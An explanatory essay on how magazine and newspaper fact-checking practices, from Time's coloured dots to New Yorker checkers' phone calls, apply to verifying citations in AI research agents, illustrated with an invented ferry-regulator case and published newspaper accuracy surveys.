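# What Professional Verification Workflows Teach About Building Verification into AI-Assisted Research

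## What is being checked, and where errors enter

In publishing, verification means checking whether the statements in a text are correct. Magazines, newspapers and broadcasters check as much as they can before publication and correct the errors they missed afterwards. They rely on four procedures. Claim-by-claim checking tests each statement in a draft against the material behind it. Corroboration confirms a statement through another source. In review, someone other than the writer reads the draft. A correction tells the public that a published statement was wrong and gives the right version.

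AI systems now search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations throughout. These reports look like the work of a careful newsroom and need the same checking. Whether newsroom procedures would help inside such a system depends on how it gets from a question to a finished sentence and which mistakes it makes along the way.

### Two meanings of fact-checking

"Fact-checking" traditionally means a publication's internal procedures for verifying facts before it prints them, but it now also means published stories that judge the truth of what politicians and other public figures have said (Graves and Amazeen, 2019, *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*). PolitiFact, a website that grades the statements of elected officials and other political speakers for accuracy, does the newer kind (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*).

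Political and magazine fact-checking differ in what they cover and what they can change. McIntosh (2025), in *Trust is a fragile plant*, points out that no political fact-checking outfit can examine every statement by every politician, so choosing which ones to check is an editorial judgment. At the New Yorker, where McIntosh heads fact-checking, checkers go over nearly everything the magazine publishes. A PolitiFact rating leaves the politician's sentence as it was, whereas a checker working before publication can get a sentence reworded, attach a source to it, put a conflicting account beside it, or have it cut. An AI system that checks its own report before handing it over is also fact-checking before publication, so the experience of magazines is more relevant to it than PolitiFact's.

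### Claims, truth and support

Suppose that a competition regulator is investigating a ferry company on two counts, its prices and its handling of refunds. On 3 March 2025 the regulator closes the part about prices. Two days later it posts a notice that gives the date and adds that the part about refunds continues. (The case is invented.)

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check on its own, such as "The regulator closed the part about prices on 3 March 2025." One sentence may hold several claims, each of which can be wrong in its own way. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written investment research, sorts claims into numeric ones, which a reader settles by looking up a measurable value such as an amount or a date, and descriptive ones, which depend on a status or a relation. In the example above,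 the date is numeric and "closed the part about prices" is descriptive.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) count a statement as supported if an ordinary listener who knew the cited pages would agree with the sentence "According to cited webpages, [statement]." They borrow the underlying idea, verifiability, from Wikipedia, which requires its articles to rest on sources that fully back them.

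Support is a relation between two texts, while truth depends on the world, so a claim can have one without the other. If a newspaper misprints a date as 13 March, a report that repeats the date and cites the newspaper is fully supported but false. If a report gives the right date but cites a page that doesn't give it, the claim is true but unsupported. A reader who follows that citation can't confirm the date, and nobody can tell whether the system had a basis for the date or guessed correctly. An automated check can test support by comparing two texts, which is far easier than establishing what happened at the regulator's office. A magazine checker looks for more than support, and McIntosh describes trying to learn whether each statement was based on personal experience, a half-remembered book, a third-hand rumour or years of study.

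Two measures summarize how well a cited text does on support. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations given that support the claim they are attached to. Take an answer of four sentences:

- "The regulator opened the case in June 2024" cites the announcement of the opening, which says exactly that.
- "It closed the part about prices in March 2025 and is still looking into refunds" cites a newspaper item about the closing and a company statement about the refunds. Neither covers the whole sentence, but together they do.
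- "The company carries two million passengers a year" cites the regulator's notice, which has no passenger figures.
- "Its main rival faces no investigation" cites nothing.

Sources fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 per cent. For precision, Liu and colleagues count every citation that fully supports its sentence. They also count a citation that partly supports its sentence if the sentence's citations together support it fully but none does so alone. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75 per cent. Using both measures makes it harder to inflate either one. For example, an answer that cited a huge number of pages after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

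Recall depends on which claims "need" a citation, and researchers draw that line differently. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify the sentences that need one. Two recall figures may therefore have different denominators. Both papers also score whole sentences, so a sentence with three claims fails if one is bad.

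### How a retrieval-augmented system produces a cited answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns learned in training. A retrieval-augmented system first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Google describes this process for its Gemini models in *Grounding with Google Search*. The model receives a question, determines whether a search would help, writes one or more search queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with a record of its sources.

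A user might ask such a system the ferry question, "When did the regulator close its investigation of the ferry company?" The wording implies that there was one investigation and that all of it is over, and a search query built from the question will imply the same. The search might return the regulator's notice, the older page announcing the case, the newspaper item and the company's statement. The system then keeps the pages or passages that seem to match, and a passage that ends after "closed on 3 March" leaves out the next sentence, which is about refunds. The model writes its answer from what remains.

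Citation is a separate step. In Google's system, a record accompanying the answer identifies spans of text by the positions of their first and last characters and connects each span to one or more web pages. A developer's software turns these connections into clickable links. A link shows which page the system associates with a sentence, but someone still has to check whether the page supports it.

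### What a research agent adds

A research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long cited report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with standard retrieval-augmented generation, which follows a fixed workflow and reasons in a single pass. An agent can choose its next action based on what it has found. The paper divides the agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing a memory of interim findings, and generating the answer. Designs vary, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds them converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Such an agent runs no experiments of its own, unlike many of the "AI scientist" systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026).

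Planning can also introduce errors. Some agents split a question into sub-questions and send them all out at once, which is fast but, as Shi and colleagues note, ignores how one answer depends on another. An agent that asks "Why did the regulator drop the case?" before learning that half the case is still open will look for reasons for something that never happened. If it plans in sequence, it can use earlier answers to revise later questions. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which the coordinating agent stops the search and calls for the final report when it judges that it has enough material or reaches a preset limit on computing resources. In the second case, the report may have a gap.

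Most of the difference lies in the handovers. Many research agents are teams of sub-agents, each a language model with a narrower job. Hirsch and colleagues describe the roles in two open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent. A searcher compresses web pages into summaries and extracts. A researcher turns those into notes with citations. An orchestrator, the coordinating agent, assembles the final report, and in MS-Agent a further agent, the reporter, writes it up one chapter at a time. The agent that writes a sentence about the ferry company may therefore be working from a note on a summary of the notice. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the software developer Willison, call compression the essence of search. A long report would be impossible without it, but compression is also how "the part about prices" becomes "the investigation".

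Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, and they test each agent's output against the input that agent received. An agent may write something that its input does not support. It may also represent its input faithfully but spoil the citations by relying on a note that had no source, dropping the source, or keeping only some of the sources the sentence needs. The claim can then be true, but the reader loses the means of checking it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the identification number of an internal note, which no reader can look up. Agents can also pass on earlier errors. In one chain that the researchers traced, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator agents both repeated it faithfully.

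Some designs finish with a check. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical one, in which a separate review agent receives all the findings and makes sure every claim has a source attached. This resembles a magazine's checking desk, except that a magazine's checker goes back to the underlying material and talks to the people in the story.

### Six kinds of error

The ferry case can go wrong in six ways, each of which calls for a different kind of check.

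| Error | What the report prints | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The right date, citing "Case Closure Notice 118" | The regulator never issued a notice with that title |
| Real source that does not say it | The right date, citing the page that announced the case | That page is older than the closing |
| Misread date or number | "closed the part about prices on 5 March" | 5 March is the day the notice went up |
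| Lost qualification | "closed its investigation on 3 March" | The part about refunds continues |
| Source that is itself wrong | "closed the part about prices on 13 March", citing the newspaper | The newspaper misprinted the date |
| Overstated conclusion | "The investigation brought ferry prices down" | The sources show an investigation and a fall in prices, and no link between them |

An invented source enters when the model composes a reference instead of copying one from the pages it retrieved. A misspelling in a real reference, such as "Smtih" for "Smith" (an example from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026), still lets a reader find the work, but an invented reference points to no real work. Software can catch many invented references. Hirsch and colleagues used each system's log to list the addresses it had visited, and threw out any citation that was not on the list.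 A dead link is weaker evidence of invention, because the page may have existed and moved. Haque and colleagues therefore separate claims that nobody can verify from claims that are absent from the cited page.

When a source is real but doesn't support the claim, the error is harder to spot, because the link works and the page is on the right subject. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) therefore check separately whether the link opens, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. One of their test sentences calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but the citation fails because the book defines them as infinite sums. In the ferry case, the error enters at retrieval or at citation, when a page about the case is used instead of the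 page about its closing.

Misreading errors enter when a model reads a source or takes notes. A regulator's notice may carry the date of the decision, the date of posting and a deadline for comments, and "03/05/2025" means March 5 to an American reader and 3 May to a British one. The wrong figure often appears on the right page, so a quick look at the source can seem to confirm it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined numbers in papers written by AI agents, found that most of the unsupported ones were real numbers in the wrong place, such as a standard deviation printed as a mean, or an older method's result credited to the new one. Models make similar mistakes with names and with the direction of a change, as when a report names the wrong company or writes "closed" for "reopened".

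Qualifications get lost when text is shortened, and a research agent shortens text at nearly every step. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort bad citations of real papers into nine categories, several of which are relevant here. Over-generalization applies a finding about Twitter, for example, to all social media. The opposite error presents a general finding as a narrow one. With partial evidence, the source supports half of the sentence but doesn't address the rest, as if the report had added that the regulator closed the case "after the company promised refunds". The categories can be hard to separate. When two researchers independently sorted samples of the altered citations, their agreement was 0.63 on one set and 0.76 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The six kinds of error in the table also overlap, so a single bad sentence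 can belong to two of them.

A source may already be wrong before an AI system uses it. If the report matches the newspaper, comparing the two will not reveal the newspaper's misprint. Nor will comparison reveal that a source is outdated, as the regulator's March notice would be if the regulator reopened the matter in June. Finding such errors takes another source, or a judgment about which source to believe. McIntosh's rule is that a source's value depends mostly on its access to information and the quality of that information, which favours the regulator over the newspaper on the date of the regulator's own decision. Shi and colleagues describe AI systems that attempt something similar by giving more weight to more credible sources. This helps only if the system retrieves both pages, because an agent that finds only the newspaper has no conflict to resolve.

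An overstated conclusion, also called smoothing, is firmer or broader than the cited evidence as a whole warrants. It usually enters last, when the final writer combines the notes. Suppose the report contains three claims, each with a sound citation: the regulator opened its case in June 2024, ferry prices fell that autumn, and the regulator closed the part about prices in March. The report then concludes that the investigation brought prices down. A line-by-line checker will pass the first three claims. The conclusion may carry all three citations, each real, accurate and relevant, but together they don't show that the investigation caused the fall in prices.

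## How magazine fact-checkers check an article

Magazine fact-checkers began by checking individual words and only later took responsibility for an article's overall meaning. Time's first checker, who started in 1923, verified names, dates and other basic facts. In the early 1940s Patricia Divver, the head of Time's research department, taught her staff to also ask whether the facts made sense together. Asking this would expose the ferry report's overstated conclusion about prices.

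### How the job began

*Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017) describes Time as a pioneer in hiring people specifically to check articles before publication. Earlier efforts, such as the New York World's accuracy bureau, focused on errors already in print. Nancy Ford, the first checker, joined Time as a secretarial assistant who clipped newspapers for the writers, and she soon began checking their finished articles too. She phoned the New York Public Library's information desk for help with almost anything. On press nights she and her colleagues took a taxi to the printer's with an almanac, a *Who's Who*, a dictionary and a Bible, and often stayed until three or four in the morning.

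The New Yorker began rigorous checking in 1927. That year it published a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay that described her father, a schoolteacher, as a stevedore. McIntosh writes that the embarrassment led the magazine's founding editor, Harold Ross, to set up a checking department, and *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019) adds that Millay's mother threatened to sue for libel.

Time hired women as checkers and, at first, only men as writers and editors. Ford recalled that she enjoyed being able to say what she thought without having to be respectful, but under later guidelines, checkers were supposed to question writers in a ladylike tone. When a mistake reached print, Time used a weekly report to berate the woman who had checked the article, not the better-paid man who had written it, wherever the error had come from. Checkers therefore had a strong reason to find errors but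 little power to argue about them. In 1971, after women at Newsweek had filed a federal complaint about jobs segregated by sex, Time rewrote its research manual. It then opened the checking job to men, and by 1973 it had managed to hire and keep four.

The checkers' job at The New Yorker grew again in the 1990s. In his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, Canby, then head of the department, recalled that articles had once taken weeks or months to reach publication. Under a new editor, Tina Brown, pieces of 8,000 to 12,000 words began arriving on a Thursday for an issue that closed the following Wednesday. This left editors less time to examine an article's logic, fairness and balance. Nobody formally gave that work to the checkers, but when a problem came up, editors asked them why they hadn't warned anyone.

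### From draft to list of facts

Canby describes checking as taking an article apart and putting it back together. The science journalist Brooke Borel breaks the work into steps in the *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020), from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT. Checking starts once the writer and editor have settled the structure and don't plan to add much reporting. If it started earlier, they would keep adding unchecked sentences after the checker had finished.

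The writer then annotates a copy of the draft with footnotes or comments that give the source of every fact, down to the page of a book or the minute of a recording, and hands over the cited files. Borel recommends saving web pages as PDFs because the pages can change. For very sensitive material, such as documents that identify a whistleblower, she suggests sending the files on a hard drive or laptop and asking the checker to keep them off any computer connected to the internet.

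Reporters can use a spreadsheet instead of footnotes to record their sources. In a guide for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, former Intercept fact-checking head Mariam Elba describes reporters who list each statement beside its source, with links, file names and audio timecodes. Someone who has never seen the story should be able to tell where every fact came from.

The checker reads the article through at least once and then goes line by line, underlining whatever could be wrong. Suppose that a magazine article about the ferry company includes this sentence: "In March, after nine months, the regulator dropped its case over the company's prices." The checker has at least five things to confirm:

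- the month of the decision
- the nine months, which the writer must have worked out from two dates
- that this regulator, and not another body, made the decision
- that "dropped" is a fair word for what the notice calls closing
- that prices were a case of their own

The last claim is wrong because prices were one part of an ongoing case. A reader checking only names and numbers would probably miss the error. The handbook includes a six-paragraph practice passage for editors, and Borel expects most of them to overlook a few facts.

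An annotation shows where the writer believes a fact came from, so the checker still has to open the source. Until the 1990s, checkers at The New Yorker often couldn't do that for interviews, because writers gave them books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes. In 1983 Janet Malcolm wrote an unfavourable profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who sued her and the magazine for libel and accused her of compressing, rearranging and inventing quotes. Malcolm was cleared in 1994, but the suit led the magazine to require writers to hand over their notes, tapes and transcripts.

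The editors considered making tape recorders compulsory as well but decided that this would restrict writers too much. As a result, Canby explains, the notes vary from clean typescript to illegible scrawl. Even good notes are seldom a full record of what someone said, because a reporter writing by hand gets down key words and phrases while listening to the next sentence and thinking of the next question. People also tend to say the most important thing after the reporter has put the notebook away, and the reporter writes it down later in the car. The New Yorker's checkers therefore prefer to read the notes and also call the person.

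### Which facts get the most effort

The New Yorker's checkers go over every line but put more effort into some than others. McIntosh writes that an article contains so many facts that a checker has to prioritize, and that whether a fact needs more sources depends partly on what is at stake. For example, where a witness saw a crime matters more than what the witness ate for breakfast.

GIJN's guide ranks the kinds of claims to check. Statements that disparage a person or an organization come first, because they could lead to a libel suit. Technical or financial information is next, especially if nobody has reported it before, followed by summaries of scholarly studies, legal arguments and statistics. Sweeping statements and superlatives, such as "one of the highest rates of", are further down. The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT's handbook adds claims about diets, medical devices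 and other things that could hurt a reader who relied on them.

Such lists rank facts by how much damage an error would do, not by how likely an error is. Elba reports that the most common mistakes checkers find come from writing from memory, and many are in names, job titles, dates and figures. A writer who is sure that someone is the company's chairman sees no reason to look it up, even if the person is its chief executive. If a checker spent all their time on libellous and technical claims, these ordinary errors would get through. This is one reason to read every line first and then decide which facts need the most effort.

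When the evidence for a statement seemed thin, the checkers at The Intercept asked themselves three questions. Could they say with confidence that it was true? Could they show evidence that would persuade a sceptic? Could they imagine a realistic case in which new evidence would force a correction? To answer the last question, a checker has to look for ways the statement could be wrong, not just for another document that supports it. If the answers weren't good enough, the checkers looked for another source or suggested different wording.

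### Finding someone who could know

A source that repeats a fact may have no better access to it than the writer had. Columbia Journalism Review's *In the era of fake news, where have all the fact-checkers gone?* (2018), by a former head of research at Us Weekly, quotes a veteran research editor who says standards have slipped. The editor says checkers used to call the admissions office to confirm that someone had graduated from Harvard College, but now may settle for the person's own LinkedIn page. Robert Scheffler, who ran research at Esquire, similarly complained that some young checkers accept birth, marriage and divorce dates as fact if enough publications have printed them.

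The best-known example of the opposite approach comes from a 2009 essay by the New Yorker writer John McPhee. One of his articles had an important but poorly supported anecdote about a Japanese balloon bomb that shut down a nuclear reactor in the United States during the Second World War. As McIntosh retells it, the checker's phone calls "ricocheted all over the United States", from Brookhaven to Bethesda and from La Jolla to Los Alamos. Moments before the press deadline, the search led to a crucial witness in Florida. He had gone to a mall, and the checker, who couldn't reach him at home, got the local police to look for him.

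The checker could have stopped much earlier, at any physicist who remembered hearing the story, but that would only have shown that the story was in circulation, which McPhee already knew. Without the witness, the magazine could have attributed the anecdote to the person who told it, or cut it. McIntosh adds that few articles need this much work. Most facts are easy to confirm, especially online, and the hard ones require persistence more than special knowledge.

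For complex subjects, The New Yorker's checkers also do their own research and may consult experts. This guards against an article that matches its sources but relies on badly chosen ones. For *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) interviewed editors who worried about this. Katie Palmer, then at Wired, said it is easy to find support for any conclusion. She wanted checkers to search the rest of the literature to learn whether a study fits decades of other work or stands alone. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, wanted them to look for what an article leaves out.

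### Calling people without reading them their quotes

The New Yorker's checkers contact every person and organization that an article mentions, unless there is a good reason not to. They go over what the article attributes to each one and what it says about them, so anyone who disagrees can object or correct the record before publication. The calls also offer some legal protection, since under American law a thorough, good-faith effort to find the truth is a solid defence if an error gets through. Canby compares the process to a series of controlled explosions, because it is much better for people to get angry before publication than after.

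The checkers never read people their quotes because, Canby says, people dislike how they sound and will take back things they really said. Instead, a checker goes over the information in the quote with them. Suppose a director of the ferry company told the writer, "We knew by January that the prices business was going nowhere." The checker would ask when the company learned that the regulator would close the part about prices, then compare the answer with the writer's notes.

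Other publications differ on whether to show sources unpublished material. Nineteen of the editors Borel and colleagues interviewed forbid it during a check. Others allow short technical excerpts, and some share quotes but let the source correct only factual errors. At Wired, checkers may read out a short passage if a summary would change its meaning. Heidi Schultz, a checker at National Geographic, would have liked to send people the actual wording. In her experience, paraphrasing causes misunderstandings, makes people defensive and can lead them to answer the wrong question.

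Both sides have a point, because they are trying to prevent different errors. A source who hears a quote read back may regret a true statement and get the magazine to drop it. But if the checker only paraphrases, the source may miss a wrong word that no one else would notice. Missing a wrong word is a greater risk with a description of an experiment than with an embarrassing remark, so it makes sense that several science publications share technical passages with sources but not whole articles.

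### Settling the wording

The checker sends the writer, the editor or both a list of proposed changes, usually as tracked changes with comments. If the checker finds evidence of plagiarism, or an error that destroys the article's premise, they tell the editor at once. The checker and the writer negotiate the other changes. For example, the checker may want a technically correct term that the writer considers jargon. Or the checker may have found a solid study that contradicts the one the writer used, and they must decide how the article should reflect the disagreement. If they can't agree, the editor usually makes the final decision.

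Magazines don't cut every doubtful statement. McIntosh describes sentences whose tone leaves room for doubt, and a false statement may stay in if it reveals something about the speaker and the article rebuts it. Magazines usually cut statements that nobody can verify. Cutting is more attractive when time is short. Lori Segal, who ran research for Allure and Teen Vogue, told Columbia Journalism Review that a print schedule gave her a couple of days to track down a fact that was hard to confirm. For online stories, her rule was "When in doubt, cut it out."

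Time also recorded how its checkers had confirmed each word. In August 1927 Briton Hadden, one of its founders, laid out a system of coloured dots that the checker put over the words of the article:

| Dot | Basis for the word |
|---|---|
| Red | An authoritative source, such as a reference book |
| Black | A newspaper |
| Green | The author's word alone, or nothing that anyone could check |

Hadden wanted red dots wherever possible. The colours showed an editor which parts of an article rested on weak evidence, which a plain tick for "checked" would not. Fabry reports that Time kept every version of a story and the material used to check it close at hand for 13 weeks, then on file for at least a year. After a complaint, the staff could look up what the checker had relied on. The dots didn't help with the checking itself. Content Peckham, who joined in 1934 and later ran the department, remembered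 that her training had covered the dots but not how to check the words under them.

Errors can also enter an article after it has been checked. When Time profiled the management consultant Peter Drucker, a checker asked what kind of dog he had. Drucker had a senile, half-blind, lame beagle, but he called it a "hunting dog", and the checker wrote that down. The writer turned it into a ferocious German shepherd. According to *The Rise and Fall of Facts*, Drucker concluded that the writer didn't understand the facts and the researcher didn't understand the story. Research agents lose information in the same way when one agent writes from another's summary. Magazines guard against this by checking the final wording against the original material and then controlling later changes. In the handbook of the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, the climate reporter Kendra Pierre-Louis says that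 editors have published her stories without giving her a last look, and that she discovered too late that errors had been introduced.

### What the lighter models leave out

Many publications have no fact-checkers. Borel and colleagues call the procedure above the magazine model and contrast it with a newspaper model, in which writers are responsible for their own facts.

| | Magazine model | Newspaper model |
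|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Someone who neither wrote nor edited the article | The writer, with questions from an editor and sometimes a light check by a copy editor |
| What they check | Every line, and whether the whole makes sense | Whatever the writer chooses to recheck, whatever sounds wrong to the editor, and basics such as names and places |
| Material | The writer's documents, notes and recordings, plus new calls and research | The writer's own material; copy editors usually consult only written sources |
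| Power over the text | The checker proposes changes and cuts, and the editor decides | The writer and editor decide between themselves |
| Record | An annotated draft | Whatever system the writer keeps |

A careful newspaper reporter may check a story line by line, as a magazine checker would, but the newspaper model lacks a checker with no stake in the story. Writers and editors have spent weeks on an article and want it to be good, and they may trust a source more than they should. Many editors who use this model described their role as a "sniff test", in which they check what doesn't sound right. That can catch an absurd figure but not a date that is off by two days, because the wrong date sounds as plausible as the right one.

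Several editors told Borel and colleagues that well-trained writers and editors should get the facts right without a separate checker. Supporters of the magazine model answered that checkers regularly catch experienced writers' mistakes. In *Vaunted*, an article on how The New Yorker checks its facts, Helfand (2025) says he turned the piece in with 79 errors. He also mentions a checker in the 1980s who found a thousand errors in an unedited issue, but says this figure wouldn't pass a fact-check.

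Many outlets combine the two models. They give long, complicated or legally sensitive articles a full check and leave short news items to the writer and editor. Undark, a science magazine, also considers how experienced the writer is and whether it has worked with that person before.

The survey by Borel and colleagues drew usable replies from 79 outlets that cover science. Only 34 per cent gave the checking to designated checkers, and 15 per cent gave it to copy editors. The rest left it mainly to writers, editors or both. About a third had no formal checking procedure, according to the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT (2018). The true figures may be worse, because the researchers approached 247 outlets and those that take checking seriously were probably more willing to reply. The informal count that prompted the survey was lower. When the programme's director asked 25 science editors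 at a workshop whether they worked regularly with checkers, about six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2018).

In the survey, formal checking was about as common at digital publications (68 per cent) as at print ones (66 per cent), although people often blame the internet for the decline of checking because a website can fix its mistakes later. The larger divide was between long features, which tend to get a thorough check, and quick news, which doesn't. Online publications produce a lot of quick news, which may explain why their checking looks so thin.

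### Cuts, staff and hours

Some of the cutbacks in checking happened at print magazines. Since the mid-1990s Time has asked its writers to do more of the checking and its checkers to do more reporting. Newsweek offered its checkers a buyout or a new hybrid job, and an editor there said that the aim wasn't to save money. Not long afterwards, in May 1997, Newsweek published a special issue in which it told parents that babies as young as five months could safely feed themselves chunks of raw carrot, which can choke a baby. Poynter (2012) reports that the magazine recalled several hundred thousand copies. One error can't show that the reorganization was to blame, but advice on what to feed a baby should be among the first things a checker verifies.

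Us Weekly, a celebrity magazine, lost its checkers faster. Before its sale in 2017, it had two research editors and several freelancers for print, and a similar team for its website. A former employee who lost her job in the sale writes in Columbia Journalism Review that the new owner kept one research editor for the website, which published about 60 posts a day, and let him go within four months.

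Some research editors don't regret the smaller teams. Scheffler remembered when seven or eight people at Esquire shared a single computer and visited a bookshop twice a week to look things up in books they didn't intend to buy. With the internet, he said, seven checkers would have nothing to do, and he was running the department with two associates and an occasional freelancer. Faster access to documents saves a great deal of time, but it doesn't shorten phone calls, and it makes the LinkedIn shortcut more tempting.

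The New Yorker, by contrast, has expanded its checking staff. It had eight checkers before Brown arrived and 17 by 2018, when most of its online articles still got only what Canby called a newspaper-level check. By 2025, McIntosh counted 30 people, almost all full-time, who checked everything the magazine published, with a few exceptions. He attributes the magazine's accuracy to "labour, at scale".

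The hours that other magazines allow, and those that two New Yorker pieces took, give an idea of the labour per article:

| Text | Checking time |
|---|---|
| Discover, item of 235 words | 3 to 4 hours (target) |
| bioGraphic, a story | 8 to 12 hours (suggested) |
| Discover, feature of 3,100 words | Up to 25 hours (target) |
| Helfand's article on checking | About a dozen hours on the phone with the writer |
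| Four-part excerpt from Neil Sheehan's book on the Vietnam War | Two checkers for two months |

At Discover's pace, a checker covers 60 to 80 words an hour of a short item and about 125 words an hour of a long feature. Pay varies widely, but Borel and colleagues found that it averaged about $28 an hour according to editors and $34 according to checkers. At those rates, 25 hours on a feature would have cost roughly $700 to $860 in 2018. One editor who asked for a full-time checker learned that the company first wanted clearer evidence that the job would make it more money.

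Much of the work of checking is the same whether or not the article has errors. Sheehan had worked on his book for sixteen years and kept his sources in 25 heavy filing cabinets at home near Washington. Canby and a colleague had to travel there and work around his schedule, since he got up at three in the afternoon. After two months they were begging him for one little thing they could change, because he hadn't got anything wrong.

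## How accurate journalism is, and what checking adds

Newspapers offer the best evidence of how many errors get through when an article has no separate checker. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, clipped 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed each one to somebody named in it and asked what was wrong. People reported at least one error in 46 per cent of the 591 usable replies. Researchers have repeated his survey ever since, and the people they ask still report errors in about half of the stories.

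### Asking the people in the story

Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, put the American surveys side by side in 2005. The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces his table:

| Survey | Stories with an error | Errors per story | Stories assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown, 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry, 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
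| Blankenburg, 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall, 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier, 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

The rise from 46 to 61 per cent doesn't show that newspapers got worse. Most of the surveys were small, and they covered very different papers. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) explains that Brown took his stories from 42 weeklies in Oklahoma and Blankenburg from two West Coast dailies. Ideas about what to count as an error also changed. Berry introduced the distinction between factual errors and subjective ones, which are statements the source considers misleading even if they are correct.

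The 2005 survey, by far the largest, covered 14 American newspapers and was part of a wider project that Maier ran with Philip Meyer of the University of North Carolina. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the procedure. Researchers clipped every local, bylined story in a paper's front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had a full sample, leaving out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. They waited until the sample was complete before writing to the first person in each story who had seen the event or taken part in it, because reporters who knew about the survey might have taken more care. The questionnaire listed kinds of error and asked the person to rate each one from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). Of the 4,800 people who received it, 68 per cent replied.

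They found at least one factual error in 48 per cent of the stories and at least one subjective error in 47 per cent. About a third of the stories had both, so 61 per cent had at least one error of either kind. The 48 per cent figure is the better comparison for claim-by-claim checking, which needs claims that are either true or false.

In 2008 Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy, using 200 stories from each. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60 per cent of stories. The most accurate Swiss paper had errors in 57 per cent of its stories, no better than the least accurate American one. The Italian figure was 52 per cent, but only 154 of 1,000 people replied, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

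| Kind of error | US stories | Swiss stories | Average severity in US (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% | 3.0 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% | 3.1 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% | 2.6 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.1 |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Essential information missing (subjective) | 27.9% | 34.5% | 3.0 |
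| Story sensationalized (subjective) | 18.3% | 21.0% | 3.2 |

Most of these errors were small. The average severity of a factual error was 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Swiss sources found more mistakes than American sources did, but trusted their newspapers more. Porlezza and colleagues don't conclude from this that Swiss papers are less accurate, and suggest that the Swiss may be less willing to overlook an error.

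### How far to trust the sources

Accuracy can mean that a report agrees with independent records, that it is consistent with itself and with other reports, or that it agrees with how the people involved saw things. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) takes these meanings from the media scholar Denis McQuail. Charnley's method measures only the third kind of accuracy, and the people involved may be mistaken or have something to protect. Blankenburg found that sources also judged reporters they knew personally more leniently.

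Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested the method by asking reporters as well as sources. He mailed stories from the San Jose Mercury and the San Jose News to their main sources, who found errors in 47 per cent of the 270 that came back. Excluding headlines, the sources listed 200 errors. The 47 reporters who had written the stories disputed 78 per cent of them, accepting 46 per cent of the factual errors but only 5 per cent of the subjective ones. Tillinghast classed misquotations as subjective because most complaints about them turned out to be matters of judgment. Maier counts them as factual, and they are his most common kind of error, so some of his 48 per cent is open to the same dispute.

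In a companion paper, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (1982), Tillinghast gives examples. One reporter agreed that a loss printed as $250,000 had been $2.5 million. Another rejected a complaint from a man who wanted his business called a store, not a shop. A student newspaper's adviser said he had talked about beer and wine advertisements, not "liquor" ones, and the reporter replied that it was all "in the same alcoholic bag". Reporters nearly always conceded when the disputed fact was about the source or had come from them, but resisted when it had come from someone else.

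The companion paper also reveals a bias in the method. Sources found errors in 42 per cent of stories that relied on one source and in 52 per cent of stories that used several. A story based on one person's account will match that account, whether or not it is true. If the reporter calls a second person who disagrees, the story may improve, but the first person is more likely to mark it as wrong.

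The San Jose reporters accepted about 44 errors in 270 stories, or roughly one for every six, but this is probably too low because reporters, too, have a reason to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40 per cent of the complaints against them, while younger ones accepted 14 per cent. Yet sources found no more errors in the work of experienced reporters than in that of beginners, so some of the younger reporters' denials probably had more to do with inexperience than with the facts.

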